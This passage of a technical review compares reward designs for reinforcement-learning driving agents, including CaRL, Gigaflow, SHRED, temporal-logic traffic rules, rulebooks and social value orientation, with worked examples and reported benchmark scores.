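R is the original reward and N is the number of steps in the scene, which is 150, so each step without a terminal event earns 0.4 points. Without discounting or soft penalties, the returns change as follows:

| Drive | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completes the route, no crash | 100 | 100 |
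| Completes the route in 10 s, then crashes | 99 | 79.6 |
| Parked car | 0 | 60 |
| Crashes halfway, after 7.5 s | 49 | 49.6 |

With the bonus, a late crash greatly reduces the total reward, and staying parked scores higher than crashing. However, standing still now earns 60% of the reward for a perfect drive. The incentive to stand still is weaker in nuPlan than it would be in CARLA, because each nuPlan scene starts with the car already moving at the human driver's speed.

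With this reward and 500 million steps, CaRL scored 91.3 among replayed cars and 90.6 among reactive ones. The best rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1. Jaeger and colleagues then trained another agent, with twice as much training, on a reward closer to the many-term kind. This reward added time-to-collision, comfort and speed-limit terms to route completion, in the same proportions as nuPlan's own score. The agent scored 93.9 and 93.1, higher than both.

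In preliminary CARLA runs, the same added terms made the agent worse because a car that never moves gets full reward for speed, comfort and time-to-collision. In nuPlan, episodes start with the car already moving, which prevents this early in training. The harm from the extra terms therefore depends partly on how episodes begin.

### Gigaflow

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) presents Gigaflow, a self-play simulator built at Apple. It simulates cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A training run covers 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Training uses no human driving data.

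The reward that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call "minimalistic" has many terms. Agents earn reward for reaching their goals, staying near the lane centre and pointing along the lane. They lose reward for collisions, for running red lights or stop signs, and for exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk. Several of these terms are the kind of hint that Jaeger and colleagues set out to remove.

Gigaflow's distinguishing feature is reward conditioning, the method of random weights that the Tartu study later adopted. One car might lose 0.1 points for running a red light and another a full point, so the same network learns to run the light sometimes when the penalty is small and to stop when it is large. Each agent sees only its own weights and has to cope with some neighbours that run red lights and a rare few that drive against the traffic.

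After training, the designer picks one set of weights and the car drives accordingly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues confirm that lowering the red-light weight makes the policy more willing to run lights. The designer still has to choose the weights, but can now try a new balance in minutes instead of retraining. Jaeger and colleagues object that learning a whole family of driving styles may take more data. Their best nuPlan agent trained for a thousandth as many steps as Gigaflow and scored nearly as well among reactive cars (93.1 against 93.8).

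A single Gigaflow policy beat the previous best results on three simulator benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 15 and attributed nine to bad starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles that ran red lights.

In a longer test, the simulated cars covered over 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. Every car in that test ran the same policy, with weights that put safety first, so none had to deal with other kinds of drivers. The cars also didn't rely on cameras, which can miss things.

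Gigaflow succeeded using PPO with a reward that adds up many terms, even though it computes each update from 256,000 steps, 250 times the size at which the Roach reward collapsed. The mini-batch experiment therefore doesn't show that many-term rewards generally fail with large mini-batches. CaRL succeeded with only one source of reward, so the two systems don't support a single way to design rewards, though both used a large amount of training.

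The amount of training may matter more than the number of reward terms. In one Gigaflow test, an obstruction forces cars from several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward without colliding, but only those on the right got through. It took 100 billion steps for all of them to get through reliably. A designer who stopped at a billion could easily have blamed the reward for the remaining failures.

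### Rebuilding Gigaflow for Tartu

Sisask and colleagues followed the Gigaflow approach with public software, a map of Tartu and two small networks. One, called Deep Sets, has a similar design to Gigaflow's. The other is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They compared the driving scores with Gigaflow's on three sets of CARLA routes:

| Routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
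| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The transformer lost most of its points by running red lights and stop signs and by failing to finish routes. It hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, with 15 vehicle collisions and one pedestrian collision in total. On the LAV routes, it covered more distance than the Deep Sets policy (80% against 52%) but scored ten points lower because it committed more infractions.

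One reason a reward of this kind need not lead to parking is that a stationary car earns little from it. With the published weights and the evaluation settings, a car standing exactly in the lane centre earns about 0.003 points per second from the lane terms, while a car that keeps reaching waypoints earns about 0.055. Parking therefore earns around 5% as much as driving, and this share matters more than the number of terms in the reward.

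Several differences could explain the low scores:

- Both networks have about 600,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, against Gigaflow's 6 million. Sisask and colleagues say that size made little difference in preliminary runs.
- The Deep Sets policy trained on 630 years of driving and the transformer on 57, against 9,500 for Gigaflow.
- Gigaflow trained on variants of CARLA's own maps, while the Tartu policies had never seen them.
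- The Tartu reward has no penalty at stop lines.

Neither the transformer nor Gigaflow trained on the maps in Waymax, yet the transformer collided in 2.20% of scenes there and Gigaflow in 0.43%, so the map can't be the whole explanation. Experience alone doesn't predict the results either, because the transformer had less than a tenth of the Deep Sets policy's training and collided about half as often in Waymax. But each of these comparisons changes more than one thing, so the low scores don't show that Gigaflow's reward works only at Gigaflow's scale.

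### What the random weights did

Sisask and colleagues also used the last tenth of the transformer's training to check whether the random weights produced the intended variety of drivers. Each car's collision weight was a random number between 0 and 1. Pairs in which both cars had a weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions.

In 49% of collisions, at least one car had a weight below 0.1, compared with the 19% expected if weights made no difference. Once one car in the pair had a low weight, the other car's weight hardly mattered, so a careful driver's own weight offered limited protection. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a crash is partly a joint effort.

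Cars trained with a very low penalty weight for hitting the edge of the road left the road more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no visible difference. A car gains little by driving into a kerb, so even a modest penalty outweighs the gain. Risking a collision with another car can gain more, since taking a gap can save time.

### A simple reward among unfamiliar drivers

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) used self-play to train policies with both kinds of reward. The simple reward covers collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. The complex one follows Gigaflow and has ten random weights.

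The main results don't compare the two rewards directly, because the simple-reward policy drives the ego vehicle while the conditioned policy controls the traffic around it, in aggressive, normal and cautious versions. The table shows scores out of 100 on 1,000 recorded scenes chosen for their difficult interactions. PDM is a rule-based planner that can't change lanes. The hybrid uses PDM and switches to the simple-reward policy when PDM finds no acceptable path.

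| Surrounding traffic | PDM | Simple-reward policy | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of the simple-reward policy | 29.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Conditioned, aggressive | 34.0 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| Conditioned, cautious | 16.5 | 44.3 | 47.6 |
| Rule-based car-following | 24.0 | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| Replayed human drivers | 20.6 | 38.8 | 41.7 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the drivers they trained with. The simple-reward policy lost 22% of its score when rule-based cars replaced copies of itself. PDM, which never trained with other drivers, lost 17% in the same change, so much of the drop must come from the traffic being harder to drive in. Among replayed human drivers, the simple-reward policy lost 35% and PDM lost 29%. Some overfitting remains after accounting for the harder traffic, but less than the raw scores suggest.

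Every planner tested also did worse in cautious traffic than in aggressive traffic. The scores don't show why, but one possible reason is that hesitant cars can block the road.

The benchmark's scoring puts the simple reward at a disadvantage. The score is zero if the ego vehicle is at fault in a collision, leaves the road or misses the goal. Otherwise it depends on alignment with the lane (50%), staying near the lane's centre (30%) and comfort (20%), none of which the simple reward includes. The hybrid compensates during driving by simulating one second of each of the learned policy's highest-ranked actions and choosing the one with the best benchmark score. Because the missing preferences affect only this choice and not training, they can't cause a policy early in training to learn to stay parked.

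### Separate rewards for cars, cyclists and pedestrians

In all of these systems, the other road users shape what the agent learns, so their rewards matter too. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, trained cars, cyclists and pedestrians together and gave each type its own reward and its own way of moving. Every agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal. The other weights are random within these ranges:

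| Term | Car | Cyclist | Pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision | 2 to 4, doubled for hitting a pedestrian | 1 to 3 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Road boundary | 2 to 4 | 0.5 to 2 | none |
| Lane position | Centre of the lane | Near the edge of the road | none |
| On the road outside a crossing, per second | none | none | 0.5 to 2 |
| Speed penalty above | none | 5 to 8 m/s | 1.5 to 2.5 m/s |

The reward for cars also has terms for comfort, direction of travel and reversing. A car that hits a pedestrian loses at least as many points as it earns for reaching four to eight goals. A pedestrian who jaywalks for five seconds loses between 2.5 and 10 points, which is more than they can earn by reaching the goal on the other side. Briefly cutting across a corner of the road can still be worthwhile, and Chang and colleagues wanted to allow occasional jaywalking.

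A benchmark run by the robotaxi company Waymo measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. The full system scored 0.721. Giving every road user the car's reward lowered the score to 0.714, and giving every road user the pedestrian's way of moving lowered it to 0.718. Doing both lowered it to 0.686, a much larger drop than the other two combined. That last version also shared parts of the network that the full system keeps separate, so the rewards may not account for the difference. Because the benchmark measures resemblance to the recordings, simulated traffic that reproduces the bad habits in them scores higher.

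The effect on planning was larger. On 80 difficult scenes from the InterPlan benchmark, the full system scored 67.5, while a version with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.2. On a broader set of 335 scenes, the gap was smaller, with scores of 70.1 and 66.7. The car's reward was the same in both versions, so the improvement came from the other road users it trained with. It is less clear whether the separate rewards were responsible, because the full system also replaced scripted pedestrians with learning ones and added cyclists.

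In the same table of results, the simple-reward policy of Distelzweig and colleagues scored 42.1 on the 80 scenes. Even the cars-only version, with its many-term reward, scored 12 points higher. This is the closest these studies come to directly comparing the two kinds of reward in self-play, but the comparison is loose because the systems also differ in maps, networks and simulators.

### Traffic rules that no term rewarded

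Self-play did produce some orderly driving without a specific reward. Gigaflow cars learned to merge alternately like the teeth of a zip, to clear gridlocks and to turn around at a blocked road in several moves. Sisask and colleagues tested particular rules in scenes that they built on the Tartu map, using the transformer:

| Situation | Scenes | What the policy did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn ahead, car starts in the wrong lane | 128 | Changed lanes before turning in all but one |
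| Main road meets side road with a stop line | 63 | No collisions; the main-road car yielded in 59% |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crossing | 64 | Stopped in 39% |
| Pedestrian walking over a crossing | 64 | Stopped in 14%, passed behind in 71%, passed in front in 15% |

The policy learned almost perfectly to turn from the correct lane, though for left turns it often changed lanes only one to three seconds before the turn. The reward indirectly supported turning from the correct lane because the simulator places waypoints along legal routes through the lanes. A car that follows them is already close to obeying the rule.

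Priority at a stop line had no such support. The collision penalty encourages two approaching cars to avoid each other, but it is the same whichever one gives way. A split of 59% to 41% across 63 scenes is close to chance. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene. The cars had learned some other way to settle who goes first, which worked because both used the same policy, whereas a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

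Behaviour at crossings falls in between. Passing behind a walking pedestrian avoids a collision with little delay, and the policy mostly did that. Stopping for someone still on the kerb only delays the car. The 39% may partly reflect uncertainty about whether the person was about to step out, since pedestrians in training crossed on fixed paths whatever the cars did.

Stop signs show the same pattern. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 violations in CARLA. In 62% there was no other vehicle the car needed to respond to, and in another 24% the car stopped to yield, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous. The policy had learned to stop for traffic and ignored the sign. Gigaflow, whose listed reward terms include a penalty for running stop signs, had almost no such violations on the same routes. That suggests the penalty explains the difference, although Sisask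 and colleagues found Gigaflow's account of stop lines contradictory and aren't sure that the two rewards differ.

Even a reward term for a rule doesn't guarantee that cars will follow it, as the detour around the red stop line showed. The rules that cars learned without a reward term also helped them reach their goal or avoid a crash. The rules they didn't learn assign priority by convention or require a stop when the road is empty. Chang and colleagues expect the same limit for SHRED, whose reward has no term for red lights or stop lines.

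Sisask and colleagues propose adding such terms, for example a penalty for passing a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. But they have not found a general way for a program to determine whether a car yielded at a stop line.

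## Traffic rules written in formal logic as rewards and constraints

The self-play cars didn't learn rules that assign priority by convention, and Sisask and colleagues had no general way for a program to check whether a car had yielded. Researchers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events, to write traffic rules precisely enough for a program to check.

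### One rule in words and symbols

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote nine rules for German motorways in this form. The first requires the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the ego vehicle has three seconds from the start of the cut-in to restore it. Slightly shortened, the formula is

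G( ahead ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut-in ∧ P(¬cut-in)) ⇒ safe )

- "Ahead" is true when the other vehicle is in front of the ego vehicle in the same lane, "cut-in" when it is moving into that lane, and "safe" when the gap exceeds the safe distance.
- ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "if ... then".
- G means "at every time step", P means "at the previous step", and O[0,3] means "at least once in the last three seconds".

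A cut-in begins when "cut-in" is true now and was false one step earlier. The formula requires a safe gap at every step, except in the three seconds after a cut-in begins. Linear temporal logic, a simpler language used for some earlier traffic rules, has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until" but can't express a duration such as three seconds. *TR2MTL* (2024), which translates traffic rules into formulas with a language model, uses metric temporal logic for this reason, as Maierhofer and colleagues did.

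The safe distance is

d = v²/(2b) − u²/(2B) + vt

where v and u are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the leading vehicle, b = 10 m/s² and B = 10.5 m/s² are their hardest braking, and t = 0.3 s is the reaction time. Suppose a car travelling at a steady 25 m/s cuts in 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, which is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes gently at 1 m/s².

| Seconds since the cut-in began | Rule requires a safe gap | Ego speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Safe distance (m) | Margin (m) |
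| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no | 30 | 20.0 | 24.2 | −4.2 |
| 1 | no | 29 | 15.5 | 21.0 | −5.5 |
| 2 | no | 28 | 12.0 | 17.8 | −5.8 |
| 3 | no | 27 | 9.5 | 14.8 | −5.3 |
| 4 | yes | 26 | 8.0 | 11.8 | −3.8 |
| 5 | yes | 25 | 7.5 | 9.0 | −1.5 |

The ego vehicle breaks the rule at four seconds. If it brakes at 2 m/s² for three seconds and then holds its speed, the gap is safe again after two seconds and the drive complies with the rule.

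### Robustness

A true-or-false verdict doesn't distinguish a near miss from a gross violation. Signal temporal logic, a related language, also gives each drive a signed margin called robustness, which is positive if the drive satisfies the rule and negative if the drive breaks it. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "At every time step" takes the smallest margin over the whole drive.

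The robustness is the smallest margin at any step where the rule requires a safe gap. It is −3.8 metres for the gentle drive in the table and +8.8 metres for the firmer drive. Shorter time steps would give about −5.3 and +7.8 metres, because the margin is smallest just after the three seconds end.

When two margins have different units, which one is smaller depends on the choice of units. Suppose a car is 3 metres beyond its safe distance and 1 metre per second below the speed limit. The smaller number is 1, so the speed margin determines the robustness. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour instead, the speed margin becomes 3.6 and the distance margin determines the robustness. The designer can first divide each margin by a typical value, but those values then act as weights.

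### From German law to formulas

Maierhofer and colleagues drew their motorway rules from the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They first wrote each rule in precise everyday language, so lawyers could check it, and then translated it into a formula. The nine rules cover safe distance, unnecessary braking, speed, traffic flow, stopping, passing on the right, reversing and U-turns, forming an emergency lane, and making room for vehicles joining the motorway.

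They checked eight of the rules against drone recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways, each lasting several seconds:

| Rule | Vehicles that broke it |
| --- | --- |
| Safe distance | 37.1% |
| Speed limit | 22.1% |
| No unnecessary braking | 5.1% |
| No driving faster than traffic to the left | 0.8% |
| No impeding the traffic flow | 0.2% |
| At least one of the eight rules | 63.4% |

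No vehicle broke the other three rules, but the recordings contained no situations that would have tested them. The percentages for single rules add up to only slightly more than 63.4%, so fewer than 2% of the vehicles broke more than one rule. An agent that followed all eight rules would drive differently from most of the traffic around it. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that an automated car could still follow them without disturbing the flow of traffic, because it reacts faster than a human driver.

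These percentages depend on numbers that the law doesn't specify. German law lets a driver pass slow traffic on the right at a "slightly higher speed", which the researchers define as less than 20 km/h faster. They define congestion as at least three vehicles ahead in the lane travelling at 10 km/h or less. The duty to keep a safe distance is vague enough that, for two cars at 20 m/s, their formula gives 7 metres, while the RSS formula with the values used earlier gives 57.

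Maierhofer and colleagues explain that lawmakers leave rules vague so that courts can judge cases with incomplete evidence, and that automated cars record enough data to apply more precise ones. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) separates a rule's logical structure from the numbers that define its terms, so a court or regulator could change what "safe" means without rewriting the rule. Someone still has to make the design choices, but this approach makes them visible.

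### Rules for intersections

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) added five rules, for stop signs, traffic lights, giving way to the right, priority signs and left turns. The authors based the rules on the German regulation, court decisions, legal commentary and feedback from lawyers. The rules don't cover pedestrians or cyclists, and they assume the ego vehicle has a clear view of the junction.

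Their definition of endangering another vehicle gives a program a way to check for yielding. A car without priority that enters the area where the two paths cross must meet three conditions:

- It must not make the other vehicle brake at 1 m/s² or harder within 15 metres.
- It must be out of the area at least one second before the other vehicle enters.
- It must wait half a second after the other vehicle has left.

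A training program could apply this test at the main-road junctions in Tartu, where priority between the self-play cars was almost random. The test would miss some failures to yield, such as those where a vehicle brakes from farther away.

The traffic-light rule forbids the ego vehicle from crossing the stop line or being inside the intersection on red. The ban on being inside the intersection could cover a car that drives around the line in the oncoming lane, as the Tartu policy did. But the formula identifies the relevant light from the car's current lane, so a program would also have to treat a car in the oncoming lane as still subject to that light.

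In recordings of two German intersections, almost all drivers followed the priority and left-turn rules. About 90% complied with the stop-sign rule, which requires stopping for three seconds within a metre of the line. Maierhofer and colleagues consider this low, because most of the vehicles never reached a stop sign and so complied automatically. The violators mostly rolled through slowly, or stopped on or just after the line. In a simulator, about 18% of randomly behaving cars broke the traffic-light rule, but this figure doesn't describe human drivers.

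### Three ways to train with a rule

A designer can add a rule's robustness to the reward, penalise the agent when a program called a monitor detects a violation, or filter out actions that would break the rule. These methods can lead the agent to choose different plans. In the cut-in example, suppose the agent chooses among four three-second plans and earns 0.1 points for each metre of progress. The robustness reward adds 0.1 points for each metre of margin at the end of the plan, when the exemption ends. The monitor deducts 5 points if that margin is negative.

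| Plan | Margin (m) | Progress only | Progress and robustness | Progress and monitor | After filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold speed | −19.2 | 9.00 | 7.08 | 4.00 | removed |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | −5.3 | 8.55 | 8.02 | 3.55 | removed |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 7.8 | 8.10 | 8.88 | 8.10 | 8.10 |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 19.9 | 7.65 | 9.64 | 7.65 | 7.65 |

The robustness reward is highest for the hardest braking, although braking at 2 m/s² already restores a safe gap. The agent keeps earning reward for distance beyond that gap, which could make it drive too cautiously. Counting only negative margins removes this incentive, and braking at 2 m/s² then scores highest.

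Rewarding robustness at every step also creates a mismatch, because the robustness of a whole drive depends only on its worst moment, while the return adds up all the moments. A car can then offset one second at 5 metres short of its safe distance with one second at 5 metres beyond it. Counting only negative margins also prevents this offsetting.

The size of the monitor's penalty determines whether the agent obeys the rule. With a penalty of 5 points the agent brakes at 2 m/s², but with 0.5 points it holds its speed and breaks the rule. A monitor can also check the wrong condition. Braoui's agent learned to break rules at red lights when the distance within which it had to brake was too short. The closest thing to a test of a monitor is the earlier comparison of stop-sign violations by Gigaflow and the Tartu policies, but the two systems differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect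 of a penalty.

A filter works without a penalty, but it requires a prediction of each plan's outcome and a fallback for when every plan breaks the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues filter paths this way in their planner, but they didn't compare it with an unfiltered agent, so their demonstration doesn't show how many collisions the filter prevented or how much it slowed the cars.

### Violations beyond the planning horizon

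A filter that checks only the next two seconds can't prevent a violation that becomes unavoidable more than two seconds before it happens. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long lorry shortly before a no-overtaking sign. Every two-second plan complies until the car is almost at the sign, and by then it has no room to move back to the right.

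They used robustness as a reward to train a network that estimates, from a car's current state, how well the car will comply with the traffic rules in the future. Every half second, a conventional planner generates two-second paths and discards those that would cause a collision or that the car couldn't physically drive. It then chooses the path with the lowest cost. A high estimate of future compliance lowers a path's cost, but a low estimate doesn't rule the path out.

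Robustness alone was a poor reward. As a car neared its goal, it had fewer steps left in which to collect points, so the estimated value of its state fell. This is a well-known problem with rewards given at every step, because finishing can reduce the total. Huang and colleagues added a reward for progress, with a weight of 8 compared with 10 for robustness.

They trained on 100 recorded German motorway scenes, each with an added no-overtaking sign, and learned the safe-distance, no-overtaking and passing-on-the-right rules separately. For a sign at 300 metres, a planner without learning began to treat the left lane as worse at 250 metres. With the learned estimate, this began at about 230 metres, and earlier in the left lane than in the right, which makes sense because a car in the left lane has farther to move. However, the network received the distance to any sign within 100 metres, while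 the planner without learning detected signs only from 50 metres. This longer range may explain some or all of the extra 20 metres.

The results for the other two rules are weaker. For safe distance, the network became good at predicting returns, but the average reward per episode fell from about 300 to 150 early in training and stayed there. Its estimates for passing on the right fluctuated throughout. Huang and colleagues conclude that their method does better than the planner without learning. They support this with training curves and maps of estimated value, but don't report either planner's violations, collisions or completed trips. The experiment therefore shows that the network learned something about future violations, but not that the car committed fewer of them.

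### Rules that depend on the past

The cut-in rule causes another difficulty for a learning agent. Four seconds after the cut-in in the first table, the ego vehicle is 8 metres behind the other car and breaking the rule. If the cars had the same positions and speeds two seconds after a cut-in, the ego vehicle would be complying. A policy that observes only the current traffic can't distinguish the two situations, although it is penalised in only one of them.

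The simplest solution is to give the policy the time since each nearby vehicle cut in. With steps of a tenth of a second, a three-second limit adds about 30 possible values for each vehicle. A more general solution is a reward machine, a small diagram of states with a separate reward for each. The agent observes which state it is in. For this rule, a cut-in could move the agent from "normal" to "recovering", and three seconds without a safe gap could then move it to "violating", where it loses points at every step.

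*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) applies this idea in highway-env, the motorway simulator, whose original reward has only a speed term and a collision term. The researchers added a formula that is true when any of the four nearest cars ahead is too close, and built it into a reward machine. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest that reward machines could also switch between driving contexts, such as one state for a motorway and another for a school street. They warn that designers could over-engineer the task by splitting it into too many contexts.

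### Ranking rules instead of weighting them

Sometimes a car can't follow every rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposes ranking rules by importance. A rulebook is a set of rules, each with a measure of how badly a drive breaks it, and a partial order, which lets the designer leave some pairs of rules unranked. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.

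One of their examples has an obstacle blocking the lane. Here the lane boundary is a solid line.

| Plan | Blocked | Crosses the line | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: stop behind the obstacle | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| C: cross the line and pass | no | yes | no | second longest |
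| D: cross the line and pass more widely | no | yes | no | longest |

Suppose avoiding blockage ranks highest, path length ranks lowest, and the line and clearance rules lie between them, unranked against each other. Plan A is then the worst, because every other plan does better on the top rule. C is better than D because it is shorter. B and C can't be compared, since B breaks the clearance rule and C breaks the line rule.

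If the designer ranks clearance above the line, the order from best to worst is C, D, B, A, and the car crosses the line. If the designer ranks the line above clearance, the order is B, C, D, A, and the car squeezes past. Once all the rules are in a single sequence, the first rule on which two drives differ decides which drive is better, just as the first differing letter decides the order of two words in a dictionary. Researchers call this lexicographic ordering.

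To handle an oncoming car, the rulebook needs a rule against collisions, ranked above the other four. C and D then rank last if they would hit that car, but a plan that waits for it to pass and then crosses the line still ranks above stopping for good. Censi and colleagues also consider an unavoidable collision. Their rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault above avoiding those that others cause, so the car hits the obstacle in its own lane rather than the oncoming car.

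They advise designers to measure how badly a drive breaks each rule, for example by the time spent above the speed limit, so that a car forced to break a rule does so as little as possible. They wrote that nuTonomy, the company where they worked, used rulebooks on the self-driving cars it was developing. Those cars used a planner to search for the best path instead of learning it from a reward. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) continues this work with rules written in temporal logic.

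### When a strict order is too strict

A rulebook has no weights, so no amount of saved time can make up for a collision, and even a tiny safety gain justifies any delay. Suppose one route takes ten minutes and has a crash risk of 10 in a million, while another takes an hour and has a risk of 9.9 in a million. A strict order that puts crash risk first selects the hour-long route. It also keeps the car parked whenever that is even slightly safer than driving.

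When rules are strictly ranked with collision avoidance first, the indifference point calculated for published rewards doesn't exist, because no chance of a successful trip makes up for any added chance of a crash. No finite collision weight can reproduce this ranking, since the difference in crash risk between two paths can be arbitrarily small. Crash risk overrides the lower rules less often in a planner that predicts a single outcome for each path, because most of those predictions contain no collision and the planner then chooses using the lower rules.

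A learning agent works with estimated risks, which are rarely exactly equal. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an agent for city driving that had four goals in order of priority (correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort), each with a threshold. Such agents keep the actions that are good enough on the first goal and use the next goal to choose among them. With a threshold of 20 crashes in a million trips, both routes above would pass and the agent would choose the faster one. Abouelazm and colleagues object that designers have to tune these thresholds by hand, and that a strict order can't treat two goals as equally important. They prefer rulebooks, which allow equally important goals.

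### Testing a rulebook on human judgements

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested whether a rulebook matches people's judgments of driving. They created 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic situations. Sixty-five people, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, watched pairs of videos in which the ego vehicle handled the same situation differently, and chose the more reasonable drive. They made 40,560 choices covering 1,682 pairs.

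Experts had written 14 rules and ranked them without access to these choices. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users ranked first, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles, while keeping in lane ranked near the bottom. The researchers compared this rulebook with models that learned from the choices how much each violation matters. They tested the learned models on situations absent from training.

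| Model | Agreement with the crowd |
| --- | --- |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of violations) | 79.1% |
| Rulebook, with a decision tree for pairs it can't rank | 78.4% |
| Decision tree | 76.4% |

The typical participant agreed with the crowd's verdict on 84.1% of pairs, though this figure is slightly inflated because each person's own choices counted toward the verdict. The rulebook and the weighted sum were about equally accurate, and the gap between them is much smaller than the uncertainty of about 2.5 points in each figure. Accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer either ranks or weights.

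They differed more clearly on individual pairs. In one pair, the ego vehicle hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. The rulebook and 29 of 34 people judged hitting the vehicle more reasonable, while the weighted sum and the random forest favoured hitting the pedestrian. An agent trained with the weighted sum as its reward would wrongly be encouraged to hit the pedestrian in such a case.

In another pair, one drive left far too little room for a vehicle on the right, and the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook places staying on the correct side of the road above keeping clearance, so it ranked the first drive higher. All 14 people who saw the pair chose the second. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-priority rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data.

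The choices also exposed faults in the rules. The experts had no rule about yielding at pedestrian crossings, and their rule about distance from people on the pavement made the rulebook rank a lane change above staying in lane, which all 14 people judged more reasonable. The test left out traffic lights, stop signs and bicycles, and the videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had occurred. Extending the rulebook to more situations would take a lot of work, because the experts have to consider every pair of rules, and the number of pairs rises from 91 with 14 rules to 435 with 30.

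## Experiments with rewards that count other road users

Most driving rewards measure only what happens to the ego vehicle. They leave out the time other people lose because of it, the braking it forces on them, and the fear and risk it causes. Even the collision term usually counts only crashes that involve the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle cuts in and the two cars behind it hit each other, it receives no collision penalty.

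Suppose a car on a slip road can squeeze into motorway traffic now or wait for a larger gap. Squeezing in saves it two seconds, but the five cars behind it have to brake and lose three seconds each. The invented reward from the start of this report subtracts 0.2 points per second, so squeezing in earns 0.4 points more than waiting. The 15 seconds that the other drivers lose have no effect on the return.

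Trained policies do take gaps that make other cars brake. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), simulated cars joining a roundabout tended to enter ahead of any circulating car more than 1.39 seconds away, even though the circulating cars had right of way. Human drivers gave way until the gap exceeded 3.89 seconds. A safety filter had certified each simulated entry, but it allowed entries that forced the circulating car to brake.

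### One angle for selfishness and altruism

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the weight a person gives to someone else's outcome relative to their own. They express it as an angle φ, and driving researchers use the same angle to combine two rewards:

R = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (others' reward)

When the angle φ is 0°, only the agent's own reward counts. At 45° the agent's reward and the others' reward count equally, and at 90° only the others' reward counts. At a negative angle, the agent gains when others lose. This is a weighted-sum reward with one adjustable weight, because each point of the others' reward counts as much as tan φ points of the agent's own.

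The result also depends on how the designer combines the other drivers' rewards. The table scores merging now against waiting, at one point per second:

| Others' reward | Own | Others | R at 0° | R at 45° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum over the five delayed cars | +2 | −15 | 2 | −9.2 |
| Average over the five delayed cars | +2 | −3 | 2 | −0.7 |
| Average over ten cars, five of them unaffected | +2 | −1.5 | 2 | 0.4 |

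At 0° the car always merges. At 45° it waits in the first two cases but merges when five unaffected cars are nearby, although the delay it causes is the same. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) averages over adjacent vehicles in this way. The money-based reward that Knox and colleagues propose corresponds to the first row at 45°, because it adds up the effects on everyone.

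*SocialDriveGen* (2025) points out that a single angle also can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone's safety, including their own.

### Estimating the angle from human driving

In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) estimated the angle from recordings of 92 merges on US Highway 101. They first used the recordings to learn what drivers generally seem to value. For each driver, their program then predicts a path for every candidate angle, assuming that all drivers respond to one another as well as they can. It selects the angle whose predicted path best matches the real one as the most likely, and updates this estimate during the merge.

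They compared four ways of predicting the drivers' paths. The errors are mean squared distances, relative to the first method:

| Assumption about the drivers | Error |
| --- | --- |
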